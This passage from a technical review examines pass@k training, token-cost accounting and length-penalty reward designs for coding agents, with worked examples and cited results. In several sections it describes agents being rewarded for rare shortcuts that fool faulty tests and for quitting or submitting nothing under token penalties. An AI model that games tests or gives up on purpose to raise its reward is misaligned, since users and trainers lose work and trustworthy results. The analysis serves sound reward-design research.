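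Chen and colleagues report that the method raised pass@k without harming pass@1. In one example, a 7B model improved further on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, when training continued after the pass@k phase. This resembles annealing k, but it isn't evidence about code.

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that methods that adjust advantages and methods that follow the gradient of pass@k all maximize some function of a task's success rate, even if their designers never wrote that function down. The function's slope is the weight the method gives to an improvement on the task. With many attempts per task, ordinary GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, and Pass@k Training maximizes $\frac{2}{k}\arcsin\sqrt{\text{pass@}k}$. The table gives the slopes for k = 4. Only comparisons within a row matter, because the learning rate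 can rescale a whole row.

| Method | Task solved 5% of the time | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, single attempts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, single attempts | 4.59 | 2.00 | 4.59 |
| Direct pass@4 gradient | 3.43 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| Pass@4 Training | 2.21 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

GRPO gives equal weight to a task the agent almost always solves and one it almost never solves. The direct pass@4 gradient gives the hard task nearly 7,000 times the weight of the easy one, while Pass@4 Training gives it about 44 times the weight. Pass@4 Training's smaller preference for hard tasks might help explain why Chen and colleagues saw no loss of pass@1, though nobody has tested this.

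A trainer can also start from the objective, by choosing any smooth function $F$ of the success rate $p$ to maximize and multiplying the GRPO advantages by $F'(\hat{p})\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the group that passed. One common adjustment multiplies the advantages by $1-\hat{p}$ to favor hard tasks. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this amounts to adding a bonus of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ to GRPO's objective. The bonus is largest at a 50% success rate, so it discourages the model from becoming too certain.

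They also correct a source of bias in the direct method. The weight on an attempt should depend on the chance that other attempts fail, so the estimate must exclude the attempt's own result. Attempt A has one success among the other seven, which gives a 57% chance that three of them all fail. Attempt C has two successes among its other seven, which gives 29%. Using one value for the whole group is simpler, but the update doesn't follow the pass@k gradient exactly. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that an earlier implementation had this bias.

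### When hard tasks pull against easy ones

With pass/fail rewards, pass@k doesn't directly encourage a model to produce k different solutions, although Chen and colleagues expected it to. The attempts are independent samples from one model, so pass@k on a single task depends only on the model's success rate on that task. Any update that raises pass@1 on the task also raises its pass@k. Even so, training for pass@k sometimes lowers pass@1.

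In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) trace the loss in pass@1 to interference between tasks. Two tasks interfere negatively if a small update that improves one makes the other worse. Training on pass@k puts most of the weight on hard tasks, so it can make the model worse at easy tasks that interfere with them. Barakat and colleagues prove that when this effect is strong enough, a small update in the direction of higher pass@k lowers average pass@1.

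A toy example illustrates the proof with a model that solves a hard task about 10% of the time and an easy one about 86% of the time. At k = 10, the hard task has a weight of 3.9 and the easy one a weight of 0.0000002. One update raises average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowers average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46.

The effect also appeared in real training on mathematics. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs. Over 500 steps, average pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The directions that would improve pass@1 and pass@8 were almost unrelated at the start, with a cosine similarity of +0.03, but partly opposed by the end, with a similarity of −0.25.

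For code, the researchers measured interference but did not train a model. About 5.6% of task pairs interfered negatively for a small Qwen model on HumanEval, and 23.3% did for Llama 3.1 8B on 60 MBPP tasks. The five strongest cases on HumanEval all involved tasks the model solved at least 69% of the time, and pass@k with a large k would give those tasks little weight. But a separate plot shows hard HumanEval tasks conflicting with the average, so the conditions for a loss exist there, though its likely size is unknown.

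Pass@k training can conflict with pass@1 only when some tasks interfere negatively. On the ARC puzzles, the models solved almost nothing before training, and pass@1 rose sharply. The instruction-trained mathematics model already solved 70% of problems on one attempt, so its pass@1 had much further to fall. A trainer can detect the problem by tracking pass@1 separately on tasks that the model solved often before training. If it falls, lowering k or capping the weight on hard tasks should help. Barakat and colleagues also suggest combining the two objectives.

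### Whether the user gets k tries

A gain in pass@k helps only someone who can run k attempts and recognize a good one. Barakat and colleagues point out that many users don't have the time or money for repeated attempts, or have no reliable way to check the results.

The HumanEval results show how well a developer must choose among attempts to benefit from training for k = 8. With Gemma, ordinary training gives a pass@1 of 37.7% and a pass@8 of 55.1%, while training for k = 8 gives 35.8% and 65.6%. Suppose a developer runs eight attempts and chooses one with a method that recovers the same fraction of the gap between pass@1 and pass@8 under either kind of training. Training for k = 8 is then better if that fraction exceeds 16% for Gemma or 40% for Llama.

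If a developer chooses among the attempts by log-probability, which recovered about 17% of the possible gain in the Codex study, pass@k training would be barely worthwhile for Gemma and would make Llama worse. Filtering the attempts with example tests, which recovered about 90% on introductory problems, would be easily enough to make the training worthwhile for either model. A developer with good tests therefore has a much stronger reason to train for pass@k than one who has to judge the code by reading it.

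Training for pass@k also makes a faulty test suite more harmful. If the tests wrongly accept 2% of attempts at a task the agent can't solve, an increase in this false success rate gets a weight of 3.8 at k = 4, compared with 0.5 for a task the agent correctly solves half the time. A shortcut that rarely works also gets a high weight. Reviewing the rare passes therefore matters even more in training than in measurement.

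None of these studies trained an agent to change a whole repository. For that work, the 16 attempts per task used in the coding experiments could take millions of tokens, and the regression tests would identify only some of the bad changes. Pass@1 is still the right target for users who will submit a single attempt. A period of pass@k training might help such an agent learn tasks on which it has stalled, provided that training ends with k = 1 and pass@1 on separate tasks is at least as high as it would have been without pass@k training.

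## Comparing agents at equal token cost

Pass@k ignores how many tokens each attempt uses, although in the invented example F used 10,000 and G used 900,000.

Counting attempts is even less reliable when an agent repairs its own code. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) studied models that write a program, see the error from a failed test, explain what went wrong and write a corrected program. Its main comparison counts the first program and the repair as two samples and compares the result with pass@2. This leaves out the explanation, which the model also had to write. Olausson and colleagues note that this risks exaggerating the benefit of repair, so they also counted tokens.

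### Which tokens to count

A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole conversation at every step, including file contents and command output. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, the conversation is 200,000 tokens long after 40 steps, but the model has received 4.1 million tokens of input in total. Providers can store the part that hasn't changed since the last call, called cached input, and charge less for it. New material is called fresh input, and the text the model writes is called output.

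Repeated input can make up nearly all of the total. In evaluation, Liufu and colleagues' final model used about 1.89 million tokens in one attempt. Late in training, in a different harness, the model wrote only about 16,000 tokens in an attempt. By these figures, counting only output would miss about 99% of the tokens.

Output token counts should include any reasoning the model writes before its answer. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, let seven models repair their failed HumanEval programs and compared the tokens each used per percentage point gained. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked the most efficient, with 162,000 tokens in total and 9,500 per point. But those counts leave out its internal reasoning, which raises the total to about 994,000 tokens and the rate to about 58,000 per point, the highest of the seven.

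The evaluator should also count tokens used for feedback in a repair loop and for calls to helper models, such as one that summarizes a long conversation. The total should include failed attempts because they cost money too. The evaluator should state a rule for crashes caused by the test machine. If a crashed attempt counts as a failure that used no tokens, an unreliable machine lowers both the agent's success rate and its average token count per attempt.

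### Weighting the tokens

A raw total gives a cached token the same weight as a newly written one, though providers charge much more for the new one. Yu and Yang (2026), in *Evolving Ensemble of Agents*, weighted each kind of token when they compared ways of organizing agents that redesign part of a neural network:

$$T_{\text{eq}} = T_{\text{cached}} + 2\,T_{\text{fresh}} + 12\,T_{\text{output}}$$

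They based the weights on the relative list prices of GPT-5.4, the model behind their agents.

Weighting tokens by price can change which attempt looks cheaper. Suppose A's 400,000 tokens in the invented example were 370,000 cached, 20,000 fresh and 10,000 output. With weights of 1, 2 and 12 for these types, A's weighted cost is 370,000 + 40,000 + 120,000 = 530,000. If C's 300,000 tokens were 200,000 cached, 60,000 fresh and 40,000 output, its weighted cost would be 200,000 + 120,000 + 480,000 = 800,000. C uses fewer tokens than A but costs more at these prices.

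In Yu and Yang's experiment, 94.1% of the input was cached. Judging by their totals, output made up about 1% of the raw tokens but roughly a tenth of the weighted cost.

The weights depend on one provider's prices at one time. With Yu and Yang's weights, 100 input tokens with their share of caching cost 105.9 units. If cached input cost a tenth as much as fresh input instead of half, the same tokens would cost 30.6 units. An agent that rereads long conversations would then look much cheaper without having changed. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw count of each kind of token so readers can apply other prices.

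### Money, computing operations and time

Tokens are only one way to measure cost, and each alternative has its own gaps:

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw tokens | Amount of text the model processed | Differences between kinds of token and between models |
| Price-weighted tokens | Relative cost of each kind of token for one model | Price differences between models |
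| Money | What the user pays | The resources used, which prices and discounts can hide |
| Computing operations | Calculations by the model | Memory use and idle hardware |
| Time | How long the user waits | How many machines worked in parallel |

Raw token counts are especially hard to compare across models because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A project of 400,000 characters is 100,000 tokens at four characters per token but 125,000 at 3.2. An evaluator can compare how much text two agents processed by running both records through the same tokenizer. To compare bills, the evaluator should apply each model's prices to its own token count.

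Model size matters more. A common estimate is that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. In Arimbur's repair experiment, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, used 195,000 tokens, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, used 112,000. The larger model used 43% fewer tokens but about five times as many operations. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. The estimate can't be made for models whose developers don't publish their size.

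Tokens can also be weighted by processing time. Liufu and colleagues estimate this time by assuming that a server reads 15,500 tokens per second and writes 145, so writing one token takes as long as reading 107. In Yu and Yang's price weights, an output token costs six times as much as a fresh input token. An agent that writes a lot will therefore compare worse on time than on price.

None of the token measures includes the computing used by programs that an agent runs. Yu and Yang's total excludes the use of graphics processors to train each candidate network. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, gave one agent a tool that load-tests a system and measures where it spends its time. The agent's average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7 out of 100, though they ran this version only once. The evaluator should report the machine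 time for load tests separately, since token counts don't include it.

### Tokens per solved task

The simplest way to combine token use and success is to divide all the tokens spent, including those spent on failures, by the number of successes. In the invented example, the eight attempts used 2.3 million tokens and two resolved the task, so the agent used 1.15 million tokens per resolved attempt. Without the regression gate, B also counts as resolved and the figure falls to 0.77 million. A weaker test suite therefore makes an agent look more token-efficient as well as more capable.

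If every task gets one attempt, the ratio equals the average tokens per attempt divided by the success rate. Here that is 287,500 / 0.25 = 1.15 million. It is also the expected number of tokens the agent would use on this task until it succeeds, provided the attempts are independent and someone can recognize a success. Averaging only A and G would give 650,000, which leaves out the million tokens used in failed attempts.

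If the benchmark gives partial scores, the number of tokens per solved task depends on which score the evaluator counts as solved. Agents in the study by Zhang and colleagues try to speed up systems that the researchers deliberately slowed down. The OpenHands harness with the GLM-5.2 model made the system faster in 53.3% of runs and fully restored its speed in 21.5%. Claude Code with Qwen3.7-Max made it faster in 45.6% and fully restored its speed in 22.6%. If both used the same number of tokens per run, the GLM agent would use fewer tokens per improvement, and the Qwen agent would use slightly fewer per full repair.

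### Pass@t and the success-cost curve

A ratio describes one way of running an agent, but a user can choose how many attempts to allow. Olausson and colleagues propose pass@t, which pairs the success rate of each setting with the average number of tokens it used:

$$\text{pass@}t = \mathbb{E}[\text{success}] \quad \text{at} \quad t = \mathbb{E}[\text{tokens used}]$$

The evaluator chooses a setting, such as four attempts per task, runs the agent on the whole benchmark and plots one point. Repeating this for other settings gives a curve of success against tokens used. The evaluator sets k, the number of attempts allowed, in advance but has to measure t, the number of tokens used, because an agent that stops after a success uses fewer tokens when it succeeds early.

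For the invented example, the curve can come from the same eight attempts. The table averages over every order in which they could have occurred:

| Attempts allowed | Chance of success | Average tokens, running all attempts | Average tokens, stopping at the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 288,000 | 288,000 |
| 2 | 46% | 575,000 | 516,000 |
| 4 | 79% | 1,150,000 | 820,000 |
| 8 | 100% | 2,300,000 | 983,000 |

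Running attempts one by one takes longer than running them all at once but uses fewer tokens. The savings require tests that can identify a correct change.

An average of t tokens differs from a limit of t tokens. The first row gives a 25% success rate at an average of 288,000 tokens, but neither A nor G would have finished under a hard limit of 288,000 tokens per attempt. A limit of 500,000 would have let A finish but not G. A developer with a fixed budget for each task needs a curve based on hard limits, ideally from new runs, since an agent that is told its limit may work differently.

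An agent whose curve is higher at every token cost is the better choice at any budget in the tested range, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on the budget. Each point also needs repeated runs and an interval around the difference between agents, because scores can vary widely between identical runs. One of the nine combinations of harness and model that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 46.6, 34.8 and 39.3 in three such runs.

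### A 40-fold difference between harnesses

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks:

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, pass rate | Qwen 3.6 Plus, tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, pass rate | MiniMax M2.5, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
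| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

They conclude that the choice of harness can change the cost about 40-fold but the pass rate by at most 8 percentage points. With 50 tasks, most of the differences in pass rate could be due to chance.

The 40-fold figure is doubtful because the harnesses record token use differently. The totals for OpenHands and OpenCode include cached input, while Goose reports a single total without a breakdown. For Qwen, Goose's total is about 13,000 tokens per task over 18 turns, or about 750 per turn. A turn that resends the instructions and the whole conversation should use far more.

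Goose may have reported the length of the conversation at the end instead of the sum over all calls. If so, and if the conversation grew evenly, the true total would be about 9.5 times as high, and OpenCode would use about four times as many tokens as Goose instead of 40. Totals are comparable only if they count the same things, so the ratio could be wrong even if Goose does report totals, as Vats and Golev argue. A quick check is to divide each total by the number of calls. If the total covers every call, the average can't be smaller than the number of tokens in the instructions sent with each call.

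OpenHands and OpenCode have more comparable records. At identical pass rates, OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax. Different run limits may explain part of this gap, because OpenHands stopped after 40 turns and OpenCode had only a 15-minute time limit. Between 12% and 29% of OpenCode's runs reached 40 turns.

### Repairing a failed attempt or starting again

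An agent whose code fails can use its next tokens to repair that code or to make a fresh attempt. Olausson and colleagues compared the two using GPT-4 on 300 contest problems. When GPT-4 wrote ten first programs and repaired each failure once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two first programs and made ten repairs of each, its success rate was only 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Varied first programs raise the chance that at least one is close enough to correct for a repair to work.

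Measuring cost in tokens gave broadly the same pattern, though repair helped somewhat less when the model worked through its programs one at a time. Poor explanations of the faults seem to have been the main obstacle to repair. When human programmers rather than GPT-4 explained the faults, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

Arimbur repeated the comparison in April 2026 with newer models on HumanEval. Each model either made up to four repairs after its first program or wrote five fresh programs:

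| Model | Repair, solved | Repair, tokens | Fresh programs, solved | Fresh programs, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens and becomes more competitive as models improve. But the repairs used temperature 0 and the fresh programs used 0.8, so the differences in success could come from the temperature instead of the feedback. Arimbur acknowledges this and says a fully controlled test would also need repairs at a higher temperature. The differences are also small, since Llama 3.3's lead of 2.4 points is only four problems.

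The token comparison is also uneven because the repair runs stopped at the first success, while the fresh-program totals appear to cover all five programs for every problem. For Llama 3.3, five programs for each of 164 problems is 820 calls, at about 282 tokens each. The repair run needed only 236 calls and used 112,000 tokens. If fresh sampling had also stopped at the first success and needed about as many calls, it would have used about 67,000 tokens. By the same estimate, fresh sampling would have used fewer tokens than repair for all four models, even if it had needed 50% more calls. The study therefore doesn't show that repair uses fewer tokens.

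Liufu and colleagues compared the two strategies on whole repositories. After a failed attempt, the agent started again from the original code, either with no information about the failure or with its failed change and the test output. They tested the untrained Qwen3.5-4B, the version trained with GRPO, and a version trained with their own method, FC-SWE, which adds a second attempt with feedback after each failure in training. The table shows how often the second attempt succeeded:

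| Training | Fresh second attempt | Second attempt with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| GRPO | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| FC-SWE | 17.0% | 19.0% |

Feedback helped only the model that had been trained to use it. This comparison controls for the number of attempts but not the number of tokens. The feedback can include up to 30,000 tokens from the failed attempt, and the harness may have to resend them at every step, so feedback would probably look worse at equal token budgets.

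### The cost of resolving half the tasks

Liufu and colleagues also allowed each model up to 11 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified, with feedback after each failure. For each model, the table shows the setting that used the fewest tokens while resolving at least 50% of tasks. Tokens per task is an average over all 500 tasks, including unresolved ones.

| Training | Attempts allowed | Tokens per task | Resolved |
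|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8.22 million | 50.7% |
| GRPO | 3 | 4.39 million | 54.1% |
| FC-SWE | 2 | 3.15 million | 52.8% |

FC-SWE seems to need 28% fewer tokens than GRPO, but the GRPO model resolved slightly more tasks. An evaluator can get closer to 50% of tasks resolved by allowing the last attempt on only a random subset of tasks. On average, the results then fall on the straight line between the settings with and without that attempt. The token counts at 50% are about 7.9, 3.6 and 2.8 million, and FC-SWE needs only 21% fewer tokens than GRPO.

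These token counts are approximate, because Liufu and colleagues estimated output tokens from character counts. The harness also used the benchmark's own tests for feedback and for deciding when to stop, and a developer usually wouldn't have those tests.

### How a single ratio misleads

An agent can score better on tokens per solved task by giving up early. The table shows this metric for the FC-SWE model at four settings. The last column shows the extra tokens used per extra task solved, relative to the row above.

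| Attempts allowed | Resolved | Tokens per task | Tokens per solved task | Tokens per additional solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7% | 1.89 million | 4.5 million | |
| 2 | 52.8% | 3.15 million | 6.0 million | 11.4 million |
| 4 | 60.7% | 5.08 million | 8.4 million | 25 million |
| 11 | 70.7% | 10.17 million | 14.4 million | 51 million |

One attempt has the best ratio but leaves 29 percentage points of solvable tasks unsolved. A user deciding whether to allow more attempts needs the last column. A second attempt is worthwhile if solving another task is worth more than 11.4 million tokens. Using the ratio as a training reward would create the same incentive to quit early.

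The ratio also favors agents that solve only easy tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 10 easy tasks and 90 hard ones. One agent solves the easy tasks using 100,000 tokens each and gives up on every hard task after 10,000, for a total of 1.9 million tokens, or 190,000 per solved task. Another agent does equally well on the easy tasks, but uses a million tokens on each hard task and solves 40 of them. It uses 1.82 million tokens per solved task, almost ten times as many as the first agent, even though it solves five times as many tasks. Reporting easy and hard tasks separately would show that the agents use the same number of tokens on the tasks they both solve.

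These figures don't include the computation used to train the agent. Liufu and colleagues point out that FC-SWE makes extra attempts in training and that they didn't match its training compute to GRPO's. Each update began with 128 first attempts, so the 67 updates behind the reported model could have included up to 8,576 second attempts. If each used 1.9 million tokens, as in evaluation, the total would be about 16 billion. The agent saves about 0.75 million tokens per task at the 50% level, so a user would have to run it on about 22,000 tasks to save that many. Many first attempts in training passed, which lowers that number, but the estimate leaves out the computation needed to update the model.

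## Rewarding an agent for using fewer tokens

An all-or-nothing reward gives attempts A and G in the invented example the same credit, although A used 400,000 tokens and G 900,000. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on training repository agents, points out that such a reward can reinforce any habit that doesn't lower the chance of success, however many tokens it adds. This seems to have happened when Li, Jiang and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models with GRPO on 640 repository tasks for *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026). On two versions of SWE-bench, the trained models resolved 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points more tasks than the untrained ones but used 31% to 90% more tokens per task.

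### The main designs

In the table, $y$ is 1 if an attempt resolves the task and 0 otherwise, and $t$ is its token use in millions. The penalty is 0.5 per million tokens, the hard budget is 500,000 tokens and the target length is 400,000.

| Design | Reward | A | G | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No token term | $y$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Price on every attempt | $y - 0.5t$ | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.005 |
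| Price on passing attempts only | $y(1 - 0.5t)$ | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard budget | $y$ if $t \le 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target length in the prompt | $y - 0.5\,\lvert t - 0.4\rvert$ | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.195 |

The early versions, from 2025, were for models that write one long answer to a problem, usually in mathematics. Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compared each answer's length $\ell$ with the shortest and longest in its group. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives the term it added to the reward of a correct answer:

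$$S = 0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

A wrong answer gets the same term when that term is negative and 0 otherwise, so short failures get no bonus and long ones are penalized. In the invented example, G gets −0.5, A gets +0.06, and the failures all get 0.

*DAPO* softened the hard budget with a penalty that starts a little below the length limit and grows linearly to 1 at the limit, so an answer that runs slightly long is penalized less than one that reaches the limit.

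The target length comes from Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*. They put a token count in the prompt and rewarded the model for being correct and close to that count, which lets a user choose the length after training. This version also penalizes answers that are too short, which makes F the worst of the four attempts in the table but gives the agent a reason to pad its work on easy tasks. A second version sets only a soft maximum. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both versions to train a Korean reasoning model. The model was trained for about 300 steps on exact targets and then about 100 on maximums, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

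### A price on every attempt rewards quitting

When the token penalty applies to every attempt, F has the highest advantage of the failed attempts, at −0.33 in the group of eight. C, which failed only one test, gets −0.76.

The effect is worse when no attempt passes. Without A and G, the other six attempts' rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation gives F +1.66 and C −1.41. Training then reinforces doing nothing almost as strongly as it would normally reinforce A's complete fix (+1.73).

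An attempt with success chance $p$ has an expected reward of $p - 0.5t$, while quitting at once earns about 0. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if

$$p > 0.5t$$

An attempt as long as G needs a 45% chance of success to be worth making. For an attempt of the example's average length, 287,500 tokens, the threshold is 14%, so the agent does better by submitting nothing on a task that it solves 5% of the time.

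A penalty of 0.5 per million tokens treats a solved task as worth two million tokens, and a user who values it that way might reasonably give up on the 5% task too. But in training, $p$ is the agent's current success rate, which training is supposed to raise, and an agent that has stopped trying won't produce the rare successes it could learn from.

*RLVP* trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The only training signal was a penalty for steps that caused errors, with no reward for a finished proof. Success fell to essentially zero on all three random seeds, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. Even with added credit for progress, two of three runs collapsed. This penalty was on errors, but attempting nothing also minimizes a token penalty, which is likewise the only signal in a group of attempts with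 no successes. In a separate experiment on four-stage file-editing tasks, penalizing the agent for each step made training less efficient.

Reasoning models trained with length penalties have shown a similar problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes runs in which accuracy collapsed abruptly as answers got shorter, often early in training. One remedy in the survey, GRPO-λ, applies the penalty only to prompts the model answers correctly most often.

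### Charging only the attempts that pass

If the token penalty applies only to passing attempts, the expected reward is $p(1 - 0.5t)$, where $p$ is the probability of passing and $t$ is the number of tokens used, in millions. This is above zero for any attempt shorter than two million tokens, however small $p$ is, so trying has a higher expected reward than quitting. A group of attempts that all fail produces no update, as with the all-or-nothing reward. Beyond two million tokens, a pass would score below a failure, so the reward for passing needs a floor.

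*FrogNano* (2026), which describes a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, uses a gentler penalty. An attempt that passes gets the full reward if the model wrote at most $N$ tokens. If it wrote a larger number, $n$, the reward is $1 - \alpha \ln(n/N)$, so each doubling beyond $N$ lowers the reward by 0.69α. A correct solution that hit a hard limit on length, turns or time gets 0.5.

Failed attempts still affect the length penalty on passing ones. Their rewards are 0, with no length term, but they count toward the group's mean. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) shows that each success is therefore compared with the average length of the successes multiplied by the pass rate. A and G average 650,000 tokens, so with 2 passes in 8 the comparison length is only 162,500. Even A, the shorter success, is penalized for the 237,500 tokens it uses above that length. If only one of eight attempts passes,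 it is penalized for seven-eighths of its own length, although the group contains no shorter success. The penalty therefore weakens the training signal from successes when they are rare and that signal is most useful.

A trainer can avoid this by comparing lengths only among the attempts that passed. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes one such method, Efficient Reasoning, and reports that it keeps accuracy higher than Kimi k1.5's length term does, which also pushes wrong answers to be shorter.

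### When every attempt passes

Suppose all eight attempts pass, four using 400,000 tokens and four using 401,000. Their rewards are 0.8000 and 0.7995, which lie 0.00025 above and below the mean. The standard deviation is also 0.00025, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then discourages the longer attempts as strongly as if they had failed, though they are only 0.25% longer.

Lowering the token penalty doesn't help, because its size cancels out when rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two attempts in a group, this division keeps only the sign of the difference between them. Kimi k1.5's length term has the same weakness even without that division, because it rescales lengths by the group's own range. In both sets of attempts, it would give the shorter attempt +0.5 and the longer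 one −0.5.

One remedy is to skip the division, which leaves advantages of ±0.00025. A variant called Dr. GRPO makes this change, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). *FrogNano* instead discards groups like this one before applying the length penalty, but then the agent never learns to shorten its work on tasks it always solves, where cutting tokens is least risky.

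### What coding agents saved

Li and colleagues take the opposite approach with their method, HERO, and reward short attempts only on tasks the agent mostly solves. If a share $p$ of the group passes, the weight on token savings is

$$w = 0.3 \cdot \text{clip}\left(\frac{p - 0.6}{0.4},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

where "clip" keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. The weight is 0 for the invented example, 0.11 when six of eight attempts pass, and 0.3 when all eight do. HERO compares each attempt's tokens with the median for attempts that had the same outcome. It then raises any negative advantage of a resolved attempt to 0 and lowers any positive advantage of an unresolved one to 0.

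In the group whose attempts used 400,000 or 401,000 tokens, the length term would give the shorter attempts +0.3 and the longer ones 0. (HERO also penalizes individual steps, which this example leaves out.) The trivial 1,000-token difference still affects the reward too much, but it no longer discourages correct work.

On SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs, the models scored as follows:

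| Model | Training | Resolved | Tokens per task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 32.8% | 4.5 million | 13.7 million |
| | GRPO | 37.4% | 6.8 million | 18.2 million |
| | HERO | 40.0% | 4.5 million | 11.3 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 45.0% | 4.5 million | 10.0 million |
| | GRPO | 47.0% | 5.9 million | 12.6 million |
| | HERO | 49.2% | 3.5 million | 7.1 million |
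| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None | 57.2% | 2.9 million | 5.1 million |
| | GRPO | 59.2% | 5.2 million | 8.8 million |
| | HERO | 60.6% | 2.7 million | 4.5 million |

Ordinary GRPO made every model use more tokens per solved task than before training. Across this benchmark and SWE-bench Multilingual, HERO used 39.8% fewer tokens than GRPO but only about 5% fewer than the untrained models, so it mostly prevented the increase that GRPO causes. HERO also resolved 1.4 to 3.0 points more tasks than GRPO. Any one of those gains could be noise, but HERO did better in all six comparisons, so there is no sign that using fewer tokens made these agents less successful.

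*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) penalizes long messages instead of long attempts. The penalty reaches 0.5 once a single message exceeds 2,048 tokens, but the combined penalty for length and tool errors is capped at 0.25 per turn. The main reward still depends only on the target and regression tests. An agent could avoid the length penalty by splitting its work into more turns, but each turn resends the conversation, so this could raise the total number of tokens.

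### Telling an agent its budget

Stating a token limit in the prompt would take fewer resources than training an agent to be economical. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach against a placebo, a sentence of similar length saying that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations. The main experiment gave an open 30-billion-parameter model 136 short Python functions to repair, four times each under every condition. The limit was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two tries.

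| Condition | Resolved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Limit stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Limit enforced, nothing said | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Limit enforced, placebo sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Limit enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The success rate was 4.4 points higher with the limit stated than with nothing said, but it was 7.2 points higher with the placebo. Stating the limit changed the success rate by −2.8 points relative to the placebo (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7), and stating a tighter limit changed it by −4.2 (−8.1 to −0.2). A running countdown did no better than a neutral message at each turn. Nabi and colleagues used only one placebo sentence, so its wording may have affected the results.

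Enforcing the limit cut tokens per solved task about twelvefold, though much of the saving came from stopping runs that would have failed anyway. A quarter of the unlimited runs continued until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and these used most of the tokens. The limit also stopped runs that would have succeeded. Based on the table, removing it took about 47,000 extra tokens for each additional task solved. On a smaller set of programs, the success rate was 63.0% with a limit of one try, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four, so a looser limit may be a better tradeoff.

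Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, got a very different result with a limit on tool calls. Their Budget Tracker tells the agent after every call how many it has used and how many remain, and advises it at the start on how to adapt as the budget shrinks. They tested it with Gemini-3-Flash-Preview on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| Limit on tool calls | Resolved, without tracker | Resolved, with tracker | Cost per task, without → with |
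|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 18.5¢ → 18.9¢ |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 21.6¢ → 23.3¢ |

A likely reason for the difference is that a repository agent has to finish before it reaches its limit. With a limit of 50 calls, the agent without the tracker used 46 on average, so many of its attempts probably ended before it had a complete fix. The tracker helps less when the limit is looser, which fits this explanation. In the function-repair experiment, the harness tested each reply as it arrived, so the agent had no final submission to plan for. Agents can also count calls more easily than tokens. Liu and colleagues did not test a placebo, but an 18.6-point gain is much larger than the 7.2 points from the unrelated sentence.

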